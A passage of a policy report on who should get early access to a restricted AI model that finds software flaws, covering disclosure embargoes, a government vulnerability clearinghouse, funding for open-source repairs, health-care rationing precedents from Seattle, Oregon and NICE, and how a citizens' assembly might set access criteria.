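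Manion thought the companies had worried too much about leaks and should have told more of the people responsible for critical infrastructure. CERT/CC normally informs a wider group, and he knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had told in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. He also recommended shorter embargoes for larger groups, because a secret this big was unlikely to last. Even a reasonable-looking promise of notice can fail. Microsoft had a programme that warned governments five days before an announcement, but the news of Spectre and Meltdown came out six days early.

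The 2017 embargo is a better precedent for handling the flaws Mythos finds than for limiting access to Mythos itself. The companies knew which products the flaws affected, so they could work out who needed to repair them. Nobody can do that for a model that might find flaws in almost any software. Unlike Anthropic's limit on Mythos Preview, the embargo also had an end date.

### Sharing repairs instead of the model

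A developer can keep its model restricted and still give outsiders the repairs. Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse for this purpose, called Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July. It works in roughly four steps:

1. AI developers, researchers or companies send in reports of flaws.
2. Software checks the reports and merges duplicates.
3. Reports that qualify become cases in an existing system called VINCE, where CERT/CC works with the software's makers on a repair.
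4. The government helps to spread the repair and tells operators which flaws are most urgent.

Gold Eagle is voluntary and can't order a company to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found experts divided. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor saw no need for Gold Eagle because private companies were doing the job well. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, thought the government could help by telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Both work for companies that sell security, and Chainguard has its own coordination project. But the government has information that these companies lack, such as which industries foreign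 spies are targeting.

Katie Moussouris, an expert on disclosing flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. Manion said in 2018 that no single global coordinator could handle nearly every large case. He suggested a network of coordinators in different countries, which would also suit foreign organisations better than Gold Eagle does. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse is for critical infrastructure in the United States. A Spanish water company will still get an update if the software's maker releases one to all customers, but it isn't entitled to advice from American officials about equipment that it can't update.

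Attackers can also use a published repair to work out the flaw it fixes and then attack systems that haven't been updated. Elderson said that working out the flaw might take only 30 minutes. A small bank that installs updates once a month therefore needs the repair, advance warning that it is urgent, and someone available to install it.

### Places and money for small defenders

A developer could reserve some places for poorly resourced defenders. This would give them the benefit they would otherwise miss, but only if they have people to use the model and can keep their logins safe. Money for staff would help many of them more.

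Anthropic found that companies could repair their own code quickly. In three weeks, customers of its Claude Security product used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says open-source software is fixed more slowly largely because it depends on volunteers, who must also coordinate the disclosure of each flaw.

Paying for the missing open-source repairs would cost roughly $34 million. This assumes that each of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known repair would take one person two weeks, the average Anthropic reports for a serious flaw, for a total of about 170 years of work at $200,000 a year. The estimate is probably too high, because many of the flaws are less serious and the two weeks may include time spent waiting. Even this estimate is only about a third of the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic offered its first partners.

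But it would be hard to spend the money well. Some maintainers don't want to turn a hobby into a job, and a newly hired engineer may need months to understand the code. A fund would also have to keep paying, since the same models will keep finding flaws.

### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

Publishing a short reason for each type of refusal would take a developer little effort. A bank that knows its security is too weak can improve it, and one that knows it is waiting for US government approval can look for another supplier. A bank told only that access is coming "soon" may do neither. Developers could protect sensitive information by choosing from a few standard reasons, but they could also use the vaguest one to avoid giving a real explanation. Outsiders could watch for this if developers published how often they used each reason.

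A right of appeal could correct mistakes, such as confusing a security firm with a hacking group of a similar name. Appeals would have to be quick, because only nine weeks separated the announcement of Mythos Preview from the general release of Fable 5. A three-month appeal would have ended after much of the head start had gone. Appeals could also be expensive. If 100,000 organisations applied, the developer refused a fifth and one in 20 of those appealed, reviewers would have 1,000 cases. An independent panel could overrule a developer's refusal, but it could not overrule an export ban.

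An expiry date would make the developer responsible for justifying any longer restriction. After six months, for example, it might have to admit every applicant that met a published security standard or explain why it needed an extension. Outsiders would know how long they had to prepare, and a rival with early access could keep its head start only for a limited time. However, safeguards may not be ready by then, and releasing a dangerous model anyway would harm the people the restriction was meant to protect. Dates also slip, as they did in 2017. An expiry date should therefore end the partner group's exclusive access without forcing general release.

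### Duties on early users

Early users could help others in return for their advantage. Anthropic asks its Glasswing partners to share lessons as far as they can, and Cisco has published its design for a system that searches code for flaws. But the ECB could only hope that American banks would help their European competitors. A bank has little reason to explain its best defences to a rival, and it may fear revealing its weak points.

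A narrower duty, to report flaws in shared software by a deadline, would be easier to enforce. Each partner could also publish how many such flaws it had found, reported and helped to fix, without revealing anything about its own systems. But a partner trying to meet a deadline may send maintainers reports it hasn't checked. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five findings from Mythos, and only one was a real security flaw.

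Developers should have the same duty to report flaws by a deadline. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic delays many reports because people must check them first. A sensible deadline would therefore run from the date a checker confirms the flaw, and the developer would have to pay for enough checkers.

### Could the excluded be safer?

Defenders of narrow access have a good reply to all these complaints, which is that a bank could be safer left out of a small programme than admitted to a large one. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software that runs on billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that could have let criminals set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. wolfSSL's makers have repaired the flaw, which protects our Spanish bank's customers even though the bank has never used Mythos. If Anthropic had admitted thousands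 of banks in April instead, many might have sent the same few maintainers duplicate reports, and one might have let a criminal use its login.

This argument works only for software that the bank shares with others. Nobody at Microsoft or Cisco will examine the program that the bank wrote for its own payments. The argument also depends on how quickly people make and install repairs. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers completed about 23 known repairs a week. At that rate they would need nearly four years to repair the flaws already reported, but in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. Repairs may be going faster than this, because the count leaves out those that maintainers don't announce and those that Glasswing partners make to their own products.

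To test the argument, researchers could compare hospitals that depend mainly on software repaired by early users with similar hospitals that depend on other software. A larger fall in successful attacks on the first group after the programme began would support narrow access. The evidence would count against narrow access if attackers broke into excluded hospitals through flaws that early users had found but nobody had repaired, or if attacks rose at hospitals that were slow to install the repairs. The researchers would also need to know about leaks, and whether a hospital with its own access would have found the flaw sooner.

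Judging whether the programme had changed anything would require four dates for each flaw: when the model found it, when the software's maintainers heard about it, when they released a fix and when each hospital installed it. Anthropic's records can supply most of the first three for open-source software. The hospitals would have to provide the installation dates, along with records of attacks from before April 2026 for comparison.

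## How well has public deliberation set rationing rules in health care?

Anyone who sets criteria for access to an AI system has to weigh factors that can't be measured on a common scale, such as how exposed an applicant is to attack and how many people depend on that applicant. Health officials have the same problem with patients and treatments, and since the 1960s some have asked the public for very different kinds of help. In Seattle, seven residents chose which patients would get lifesaving treatment. Oregon used public meetings to help rank treatments, and the body that assesses treatments for England's health service set up a council of citizens to advise it on principles.

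### Seven people in Seattle

Until 1960, permanent kidney failure was always fatal. A dialysis machine could clean a patient's blood, but each connection destroyed an artery and a vein, so doctors could treat each patient only a few times. Then Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, designed a plastic tube that stayed in the patient's arm and made repeated treatment possible. According to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought* (2010), the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients.

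Doctors first excluded anyone who was medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. A committee of seven anonymous, unpaid residents then chose among the rest. Its members, appointed by the county medical society, were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Alexander (1962), a journalist who interviewed the members for Life magazine, quotes one of the doctors who briefed the committee as saying that there were no guidelines and "we really dumped it on them".

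The members seriously considered drawing straws, but decided to choose patients themselves. The doctors advised them to exclude children and anyone over 45, and the members added a rule that patients must live in Washington State, whose taxpayers had helped fund the research. By Alexander's account, the committee's early rules improved a remaining candidate's odds from about one in 50 to one in four. These few rules, which nobody outside the room had debated, seem to have excluded far more people than the later discussions of character did.

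For the remaining candidates, the committee considered age, sex, marriage, dependants, income, wealth, education, occupation and future potential. In one discussion that Alexander reconstructed, five candidates were competing for two places. The surgeon thought that a businessman's church work showed the moral strength to bear the treatment, and the lawyer replied that it would also help him bear a lingering death. The housewife said that a chemist and an accountant had the best education. Sanford adds that the banker counted their savings against them, because their families would not become a burden on society. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. Almost any fact could count for or against a candidate, and the committee had no rule to decide which. Alexander concluded that applicants had a better chance if they had many children, had got rid of their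 money and fell ill when few others were dying.

Ross (2012) says in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America* that the committee agreed to make "social worth" its main criterion. Alexander's interviews suggest much less agreement. The lawyer believed in rewarding contributions to society but wasn't sure he would choose a great composer over a mother of six. The labour leader didn't care about a man's job, education or wealth and wanted whoever was least likely to give up. Scribner (2002) recalled that the members relied on their shared social and community values. In a 1967 article that Sanford quotes, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of measuring people by middle-class suburban values and called the region no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Sanders and Dukeminier didn't know which selection rule was best, but thought every alternative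 they considered, including a lottery, was better than comparing people's worth case by case.

The Seattle committee spared doctors from choosing among their own patients, and publicity about it helped make the shortage a national issue. Blagg (1985), in *Chronic renal failure*, recalls that some other parts of the country copied the committee, while physicians elsewhere thought that doctors should decide or that patients should wait their turn. Nobody in Seattle found better criteria, but the committee stopped choosing in 1971 because there was enough money to treat every suitable patient. The next year, Congress extended public insurance to most Americans with kidney failure.

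An AI developer that asked a citizens' panel to choose between named hospitals would probably repeat some of the Seattle committee's mistakes. The committee's only information about each patient came from the patient's doctor, and some doctors wrote better than others. A hospital that could afford a consultant to write its application would have an advantage similar to that of a patient whose doctor wrote well.

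### Oregon's list

Oregon asked the public about treatments instead of patients. In 1989 the state decided to extend Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line, when the limit had been 58% of that line, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission of five doctors, four consumers, a nurse and a social services worker would rank the treatments. The legislature would fund as much of the list as it could afford but could not change the order. John Kitzhaber, the doctor and politician behind the plan, calls this a "firewall" between the ranking and the budget.

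*Priority setting in health care* reports 11 public hearings, 47 town meetings and a telephone survey before Oregon's first ranking of health services. About 1,000 people attended the town meetings. Most worked in health care and very few were on Medicaid, so they were mostly helping to set limits on other people's care. The law exempted elderly, blind and disabled people from the list, so the Los Angeles Times (1990) objected that poor women and children would lose benefits to pay for the expansion of Medicaid.

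The commission first used a formula that divided the cost of a treatment by the improvement in quality of life multiplied by the number of years the improvement would last. Suppose capping a tooth costs $40 and makes life 8% better for four years. The patient gains 0.32 of a healthy year, at $125 per healthy year. Removing an inflamed appendix might cost $6,000 and give 48 healthy years to someone who would otherwise die, which also comes to $125 per healthy year. The formula would rank the two treatments equally, and the draft list of 1990 in fact put capping teeth slightly above operating for appendicitis.

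Many Oregonians were outraged, and the commission abandoned the formula. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* describes how the researcher David Hadorn analysed the outrage using the *rule of rescue*, the ethicist Albert Jonsen's name for the impulse to save people whose lives are in danger, regardless of what else the money could do. The formula used public opinion but did not account for this impulse. Survey respondents had rated how bad various symptoms and disabilities would be, but nobody had asked them to choose between treating a tooth and treating an appendix, so they had no chance to see what priorities their answers would produce.

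The second method relied more on judgement. In the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991), the commissioners grouped treatments into categories, such as maternity care and comfort care for the dying, and ranked the categories guided by the values people had expressed. They then ranked the treatments within each category by benefit, and moved individual items by hand where the result looked wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the new list had 709 items, with bacterial pneumonia at the top and care for babies born without brains at the bottom. Moving items by hand avoided absurd results, but it meant that eleven commissioners, rather than the public, decided the final order.

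In 1992 the federal government rejected this list too. It objected that the ranking depended partly on whether a treatment could restore a full quality of life, which discriminated against people whose disabilities made that impossible. Some Oregonians suspected President Bush simply didn't want to be associated with rationing in an election year. But the objection had some merit, because many of the survey's respondents were judging disabilities they had never had. Oregon revised the list again, and the plan began in February 1994, covering 565 of 696 treatments.

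Oregon Health Authority's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* credits the plan with extending coverage to about 1.5 million people. But research cited in *The Ethics of Rationing of Critical Care Services* found that the list produced no savings or widespread rationing, and that no other state copied it. Since 2012, federal officials have not let the state move the funding line if this would cut benefits, and the line hasn't moved, according to the Oregon Health Authority. They have also told Oregon to stop using the list by 1 January 2027. Still, the list has lasted more than 30 years, and the state continued to consult the public about it. Before the commission changed its method in 2005, a task force checked the new priorities against the values from four sets of public forums, according to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized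 List* (2006).

### Goals for a pandemic

Planners for an influenza pandemic asked a more general question, about what a scarce vaccine should achieve. In 2005 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several partners ran the Public Engagement Pilot Project on Pandemic Influenza. About 300 people took part, including representatives of interested organisations and members of the public from Georgia, Massachusetts, Nebraska and Oregon. They ranked keeping society functioning first and reducing deaths and hospital admissions second. Few supported vaccinating the young first, holding a lottery, or vaccinating people in the order they arrived.

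The order of the first two goals affects who gets vaccine first. A healthy 35-year-old engineer at a power station is unlikely to die of influenza, but a hospital may lose its electricity if she and her colleagues are all ill at once. That summer, federal advisers had recommended giving vaccine first to health workers and then to the people most likely to die. The government's plan that November largely followed this advice and put police officers and firefighters in the second tier. Guidance in 2008 moved them to the first tier for a severe pandemic. This fits the participants' ranking, but officials had held more public meetings and consulted more experts in between, so it is hard to say how much the 2005 project contributed.

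Braunack-Mayer, Street and colleagues (2010), in *Including the public in pandemic planning*, got a similar result from two forums in South Australia, where participants allocated scarce antiviral drugs and vaccine to keep society functioning. This agreement suggests that the American result didn't depend only on who took part, but it may have depended on the scenario. People who imagine a pandemic severe enough to close power stations will naturally think about keeping them running, but they might put the sickest first in a milder pandemic.

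*Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (2018) reports on 15 half-day forums in which Daugherty Biddison and colleagues asked 324 people in Maryland how to allocate scarce ventilators in a disaster. The team held separate forums for the general public and for professionals, presumably so that doctors would not dominate the discussion, and surveyed everyone before and after. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, describes this kind of forum in more detail. Participants read a background document, listen to an expert and then discuss the question in groups of four to seven with a moderator.

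The Maryland participants considered six principles and gave most weight to a patient's chances of surviving the illness and of living for some time afterwards, though they didn't want these to be the only considerations. Many experts see no moral difference between withholding a ventilator and taking one away from a patient who is doing badly, but participants were more reluctant to take one away. The researchers used the findings to write an allocation framework for Maryland's hospitals, which scores patients mainly on the two kinds of survival. The forums shaped the proposed policy fairly directly, partly because the same people ran the forums and wrote the framework.

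### NICE and its Citizens Council

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the National Health Service in England should pay for. It relies heavily on the cost of each *quality-adjusted life year*, a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is. According to *NICE and Fair?*, NICE acknowledged in 2002 that it had no special legitimacy to decide the social values of the people the health service treats. So it set up a Citizens Council of 30 people, chosen to reflect the population, and consulted it periodically on specific moral questions. In 2005 NICE drew on the council's advice to publish 13 principles for the committees that assess treatments.

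NICE did not always accept the council's advice. In 2006 it asked the council about the rule of rescue, and a majority thought NICE should sometimes make an exception for people in immediate danger of dying. NICE declined and publicly gave a good reason, which was that spending whatever it takes on one identifiable patient leaves less money for others, who may have nobody to campaign for them.

In 2009, three years after turning down the council, NICE relaxed its usual cost limit for treatments that extend life near its end. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* argues that this change was motivated by cases like that of the breast cancer drug Herceptin, which local health managers had funded under public pressure in 2005. Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, argues that NICE's treatment of drugs for very rare diseases is also consistent with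 the rule, which NICE still says it cannot apply. Neither policy is quite what the council recommended, but campaigners with a sympathetic patient seem to have had more influence on this question than citizens who had heard the evidence on both sides.

The council's influence then faded without any announcement. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* found no evidence that it had met since 2015, and reports that NICE proposed a more flexible process called "NICE Listens" in 2020. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* explains that NICE had by then given its committees increasingly specific rules that favoured particular groups of patients, which raised doubts about whether it still followed its published principles. A developer could similarly accept a panel's principles in public and then gradually replace them with exceptions.

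### Why agreement and influence varied

Discussion doesn't always bring people closer to an answer. *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* claims that deliberation has helped people who disagree to reach joint recommendations on questions like this one. But at Canadian town halls about intensive care in a pandemic, some participants became less certain. *Priority setting of ICU resources in an influenza pandemic* quotes one who was surprised at how clear she had been at first and "how completely confused" she had become. Others did not change their minds. Confusion may be a sensible response to a hard choice, but it gives a hospital little guidance. Surveys taken before and after a forum also can't separate the effect of the discussion on people's views from that of the expert's briefing.

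People often find it easier to agree on a goal than on a rule. Nearly everyone can support keeping society functioning while disagreeing about whether teachers or bank clerks are essential to it. But in Oregon, people found it easier to agree on a particular case. Hardly anyone could have said exactly how much a healthy year was worth, but many could see that removing an appendix should rank above treating a tooth. This suggests that a panel should propose principles, see which applicants those principles would admit, and then have a chance to revise them.

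How members were recruited affected what each group knew and valued. A committee of seven is too small to reflect a city, whoever appoints it. Oregon's open meetings attracted people with time and a professional interest, who understood medicine but mostly had insurance other than Medicaid. NICE reflects the population better by selecting members to match it, but a group of 30 will still include very few people with any given illness. None of these methods guarantees that the people a rule harms will be heard.

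Officials seem to have followed advice most readily when it was general and didn't require them to change their main methods. NICE could adopt broad principles without changing how it calculated value for money, but the rule of rescue would have required exceptions to the calculation. A more cynical explanation is that officials adopt the advice they already agree with and use the public to defend it. The best evidence against this would be a case where a panel changed a decision that officials had been about to make. The move of police and firefighters to the first tier comes closest, but too many other people had advised the government by then to be sure that the panel caused the change.

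### Accountability for reasonableness

If people can't agree on principles, they may still agree on what counts as a fair way to decide. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed this idea in 1997, originally for health insurers, and called it *accountability for reasonableness*. As *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* explains, Daniels had come to think that any theory of justice is too general to settle real disputes about who gets treatment. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out the four conditions that a fair process should meet:

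- **Publicity:** the decisions and the reasons for them are open to everyone.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people can accept as relevant to the choice. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
- **Appeal and revision:** people can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can change it in response.
- **Enforcement:** either voluntary or public regulation ensures that the decision-maker meets the other three.

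The Seattle committee published no criteria, so a rejected patient could not have known what to challenge. A programme in South Africa's Western Cape rationed the same treatment using guidelines that people could read and dispute. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes how doctors, patients, lawyers, ethicists and other lay people helped to draft the guidelines, which sorted patients into three categories by their likely outcome. Patients could appeal, and the provincial government adopted the policy. Social factors still affected a patient's category, a difficulty the programme shared with Seattle.

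These conditions don't necessarily require a citizens' panel. A hospital's managers could publish sensible reasons and hear appeals without consulting anyone outside, but they might be wrong about which reasons other people would accept. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* found this problem in a scheme to shorten waiting times in Ontario. Many groups helped make the decisions but the public did not, so there was no way to know whether ordinary people would have considered the experts' reasons relevant.

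Critics object that a fair process can still produce an unjust result. A state could consult widely, publish its reasons and hear appeals, yet decide that disabled people should wait longest because treatment restores less of their quality of life. Knowing that the process was fair will do little to reassure someone who thinks the decision is wrong.

The usual reply is that a decision can be legitimate without being right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to a fair criminal trial, after which we can accept a not guilty verdict even if we believe the defendant did it, because we accept the court's authority to decide. Critics of a rationing rule also need some way to settle the matter with people who hold other views of justice. The four conditions give them published reasons to dispute and a procedure for getting the rule changed.

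This reply seems right but incomplete, because courts also work within laws that forbid some outcomes even when the hearing was fair. Rationing needs similar limits. In Oregon, a federal law against disability discrimination set the limit, and it applied regardless of how many meetings the state had held.

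## Could a citizens' assembly set criteria for AI access?

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of people, chosen by lot to reflect the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers usually invite a random sample of people and then hold a lottery among those who accept (*From Clicks to Consensus*, 2026). NICE's Citizens Council was fairly close to this.

As of December 2026, there is no known assembly, deliberative poll or survey on who should get early access to a powerful AI model. The nearest evidence comes from exercises on AI risks in general and from surveys about who should control releases.

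### What the public has considered so far

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise in which 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the national population, ranked statements about how to make AI safe. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants went online to pick the statement they cared about more from each pair they were shown, and they could add their own. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond.

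Participants cared more about good oversight than about any particular danger, and the statement they liked least called for getting rid of regulations. Among the dangers, misuse worried them most. But the exercise was closer to a survey than to an assembly, because people voted individually and only six of them later discussed the results with OpenAI.

The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote the other 44, including all of the top five. If authorship made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 330. Statements that participants added late presumably got fewer votes, so luck may have affected their scores more. Still, the organisers' list seems to have missed much of what people cared about, which suggests that an assembly on access should be able to add its own criteria.

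The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence involved much more discussion. Forty randomly selected residents of 21 states met by video over eight days (Zhang, 2024, *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*). Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists told them about systems that use browsing history, health records, images of faces and administrative data. More participants wanted to hold developers and deployers accountable for harm than wanted to hold users accountable. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who was responsible. They were discussing who to blame after harm occurs, but people with these views might also be uneasy about a developer choosing its own partners for early access.

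Nearly all of the 40 participants said at the end that they could explain what AI is and does. That is encouraging, but a group setting access criteria would need to understand more than that to weigh the risk of a stolen login. Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, doesn't name the project's sponsor but recommends that public research bodies fund future assemblies to keep them independent of companies.

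Other countries have held similar events on AI:

- In early 2024, 60 randomly selected Belgians spent three weekends on AI in Europe as part of their country's presidency of the EU, according to Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI*.
- In Taiwan the same year, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do about AI-generated scam advertisements. Audrey Tang, the country's first minister of digital affairs, recalls that 447 people then deliberated in groups of ten, and that nobody's idea went forward until it had convinced the other nine.
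- In November 2025, 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, which appear in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The centre organised the assembly with the University of Geneva.

A *deliberative poll* surveys people before and after they learn about a topic and discuss it. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes one on whether public bodies should use AI to help place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive after learning about these cases. The researchers also surveyed a control group, so news reports during the study are unlikely to explain the change.

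#### What surveys can and can't say

Surveys suggest that Americans want their government to be able to stop a dangerous release. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% would give the government the final say and 16% the company. Republicans also seem to support blocking. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 81% of the 750 Republican voters would let the government delay a release that national security experts considered a serious threat. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in seven countries also tended to prefer public governance to self-regulation by companies.

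None of these surveys covered which organisations should get access to a restricted model. The closest is ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), which covered one customer, the military. In that survey, 53% of respondents said companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, while 29% would require companies to give the military full access.

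The choice of alternatives can also change the answer. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems. The ban was chosen by 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21% when it was mandatory safety standards. A survey that asked people to choose between giving a model to 50 companies and giving it to everyone would show very little about whether they approved of the 50.

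### Access to AI and power over it

AI companies often use "democratising AI" to mean making it available to more people. *Democratising AI*, by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, distinguishes this from democratising the *governance* of AI, which means giving more people influence over how others develop, use and share it. These goals can conflict because a public with power over access may restrict it.

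Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, but someone could use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. If citizens heard the evidence and decided to keep the tool for researchers, more people would have had a say in who gets access, even though fewer would use the tool. They think having a say matters more than wide use, since wide use is desirable only if the people it affects want it.

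Wider use doesn't necessarily give anyone a say either. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it still chose every partner.

A public that has a say can still choose badly. A majority might reserve a model for its own country's companies or ignore a region with few voters, so legal limits matter here, as they did in Oregon.

### How democratic was the selection in 2026?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale called the Democracy Levels, which measures how much power an authority, such as a company or a government, has handed to a democratic process.

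| Level | Who decides | What this would mean for early access |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority alone | A developer chooses its partners |
| L1 | The authority, after hearing from a democratic process | An assembly makes recommendations, which the developer interprets |
| L2 | The process writes a complete rule, which applies unless the authority changes or vetoes it in a way fixed beforehand | An assembly's criteria apply by default |
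| L3 | The process, with no veto | The developer must use the criteria if they are feasible |
| L4 | As in L3, and the process starts automatically | An assembly meets whenever a model passes a danger threshold |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes | Citizens control the whole system for deciding access |

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* project at about L1. A roughly representative group of Americans suggested and rated principles for an AI model to follow. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and used one of the principles in a deployed model.

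By this measure, every selection process of 2026 was at L0. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners and OpenAI chose the members of Daybreak, regardless of anything the government said to them in private. Anthropic published detailed criteria for its Cyber Verification Program, which made its decisions easier for applicants to understand, but the company still wrote the criteria.

Executive Order 14409 falls short of L1 because the public had no part in setting the criteria and can't read them. Voters did elect the president who signed it, and Ovadya and colleagues count elections as democratic processes. The developer and the government also have to agree on the trusted partners, so neither decides entirely alone. But if an order made this way counted as L1, almost anything an elected government did would count too.

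A higher level isn't always better, because a binding decision could do more harm than a recommendation if an assembly's members are badly informed or manipulated. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also look at the quality of the process, whether the authority can commit itself to the result, and whether the public trusts it.

### What to leave to experts and officials

An assembly doesn't have to make every decision about access. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing later whether institutions acted accordingly. Experts should diagnose technical incidents, because this requires speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials should act within limits an assembly helped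 set beforehand.

Two events in 2026 show how a citizens' assembly might work. In April, Anthropic heard that outsiders might have got into Mythos Preview through a vendor. Its engineers had to find out what had happened, and 100 randomly chosen citizens couldn't have helped with that. But an assembly could have decided in advance whether a suspected leak should suspend everyone's access or only that of the organisation involved. The Commerce Department would then have had limits to follow in June, when it heard about a suspected jailbreak, and an assembly could have asked afterwards whether a ban on every foreign national stayed within them.

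But values and technical judgement are harder to separate than this suggests. Setting the threshold for a covered frontier model takes expertise, but it also depends on how much risk people will accept, because a low threshold delays useful models and a high one lets dangerous models through. An assembly would have to express its view of acceptable risk in a form that experts could use.

### An illustration

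Suppose Congress passes a law requiring developers to follow access criteria set by a citizens' assembly. An independent organisation sends out 30,000 invitations, 1,200 people accept, and a computer draws 120 of them to match the population by age, sex, region, education and income. Because only 4% accepted, the members are probably more interested in public affairs than most people.

The assembly's members meet for eight days over two months to decide which organisations should get early access, in what order and for how long, when a model's hacking skills make it too dangerous for general release. They never consider actual applicants, so a well-written application can't sway them.

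The witnesses include an engineer from a large software company, the only technician at a small hospital, a volunteer who maintains open-source code, someone from a foreign bank without access, and a patient whose operation a cyberattack delayed. Members also hear how often logins leak and how long repairs take. They then rank their priorities in four trade-offs:

- protecting the most people, or protecting those least able to protect themselves
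- admitting more defenders, or keeping the risk of a leak low
- vetting applicants thoroughly, or giving them access quickly
- putting domestic organisations first, or going wherever access prevents the most harm

On the sixth day, staff apply the draft criteria to 40 invented applicants. If three banks get in and no water company does, the members can change the criteria before anyone relies on them. The assembly's final decision might look like this:

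| Part of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|
| Priority groups | Maintainers of widely used software, then companies that protect many small hospitals and utilities, then other operators of critical systems |
| Reserved share | A fifth of the places for defenders of small hospitals and utilities, filled after the open places |
| Risk limit | At most a 20% chance that any partner leaks access within three months |
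| Expiry date | Exclusive access ends after six months unless the developer publishes a good case for extending it |

The members choose the 20% limit, and experts work out how many partners it allows. If each partner has a 0.2% chance of leaking access each month, and leaks are independent, the limit allows 37 partners, with seven of the places reserved. If the monthly chance is 0.1%, it allows 74, and if it is 0.4%, only 18. The experts' estimate therefore matters as much as the citizens' choice, and a developer that wanted more customers would have a reason to argue for a low estimate. An independent body should make and publish the estimate.

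A fixed limit would also exclude the 38th partner regardless of how many flaws it would repair. The assembly could let the developer go over the limit if an independent reviewer confirmed that the extra protection was worth the extra danger.

The criteria take effect after 60 days unless the government rejects part of them and publishes its reasons, which puts the arrangement at L2. The developer then applies them to real applicants. Officials can veto an applicant based on secret intelligence, and a reviewer with a security clearance checks their vetoes. Six months later, half of the original assembly members and 60 new ones review who got in, whether access leaked, how many small hospitals became safer and how often officials used the veto. They can revise the criteria for the next model.

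### Six difficulties

#### Classified evidence

Members of the assembly couldn't see the government's hacking test or its intelligence about planned attacks, but they wouldn't need to for most of their work. For example, they could decide whether small hospitals deserve reserved places without knowing which supplier a foreign spy has broken into.

The assembly would run into trouble if an official told members that one of their rules was dangerous for classified reasons. A reviewer with a security clearance could examine the evidence and tell members whether the official's summary was fair. Members would then be relying on one person's word, but that person wouldn't be an official whose power they were trying to limit.

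#### The 30-day window

An assembly could hardly recruit its members, brief them and reach a decision in the 30 days the US government may have with a covered frontier model. An EU citizens' panel that covered AI among other subjects took three months, according to *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* in The Brussels Times.

The assembly should therefore write its criteria before a model arrives. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made assemblies a permanent part of city government, and a permanent assembly on access could meet again for a weekend if a new model didn't fit the existing rules. This would happen eventually, because criteria for a model that can hack might make little sense for one that can design a biological virus.

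AI tools might speed up the discussion by summarising thousands of people's views. But *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) concludes only that parts of this approach work in carefully designed settings. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites an Economist investigation which found that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in a survey of 88 countries. Having Claude summarise what people think of Anthropic's power to choose its partners would also create a conflict of interest.

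#### Influence of the sponsor

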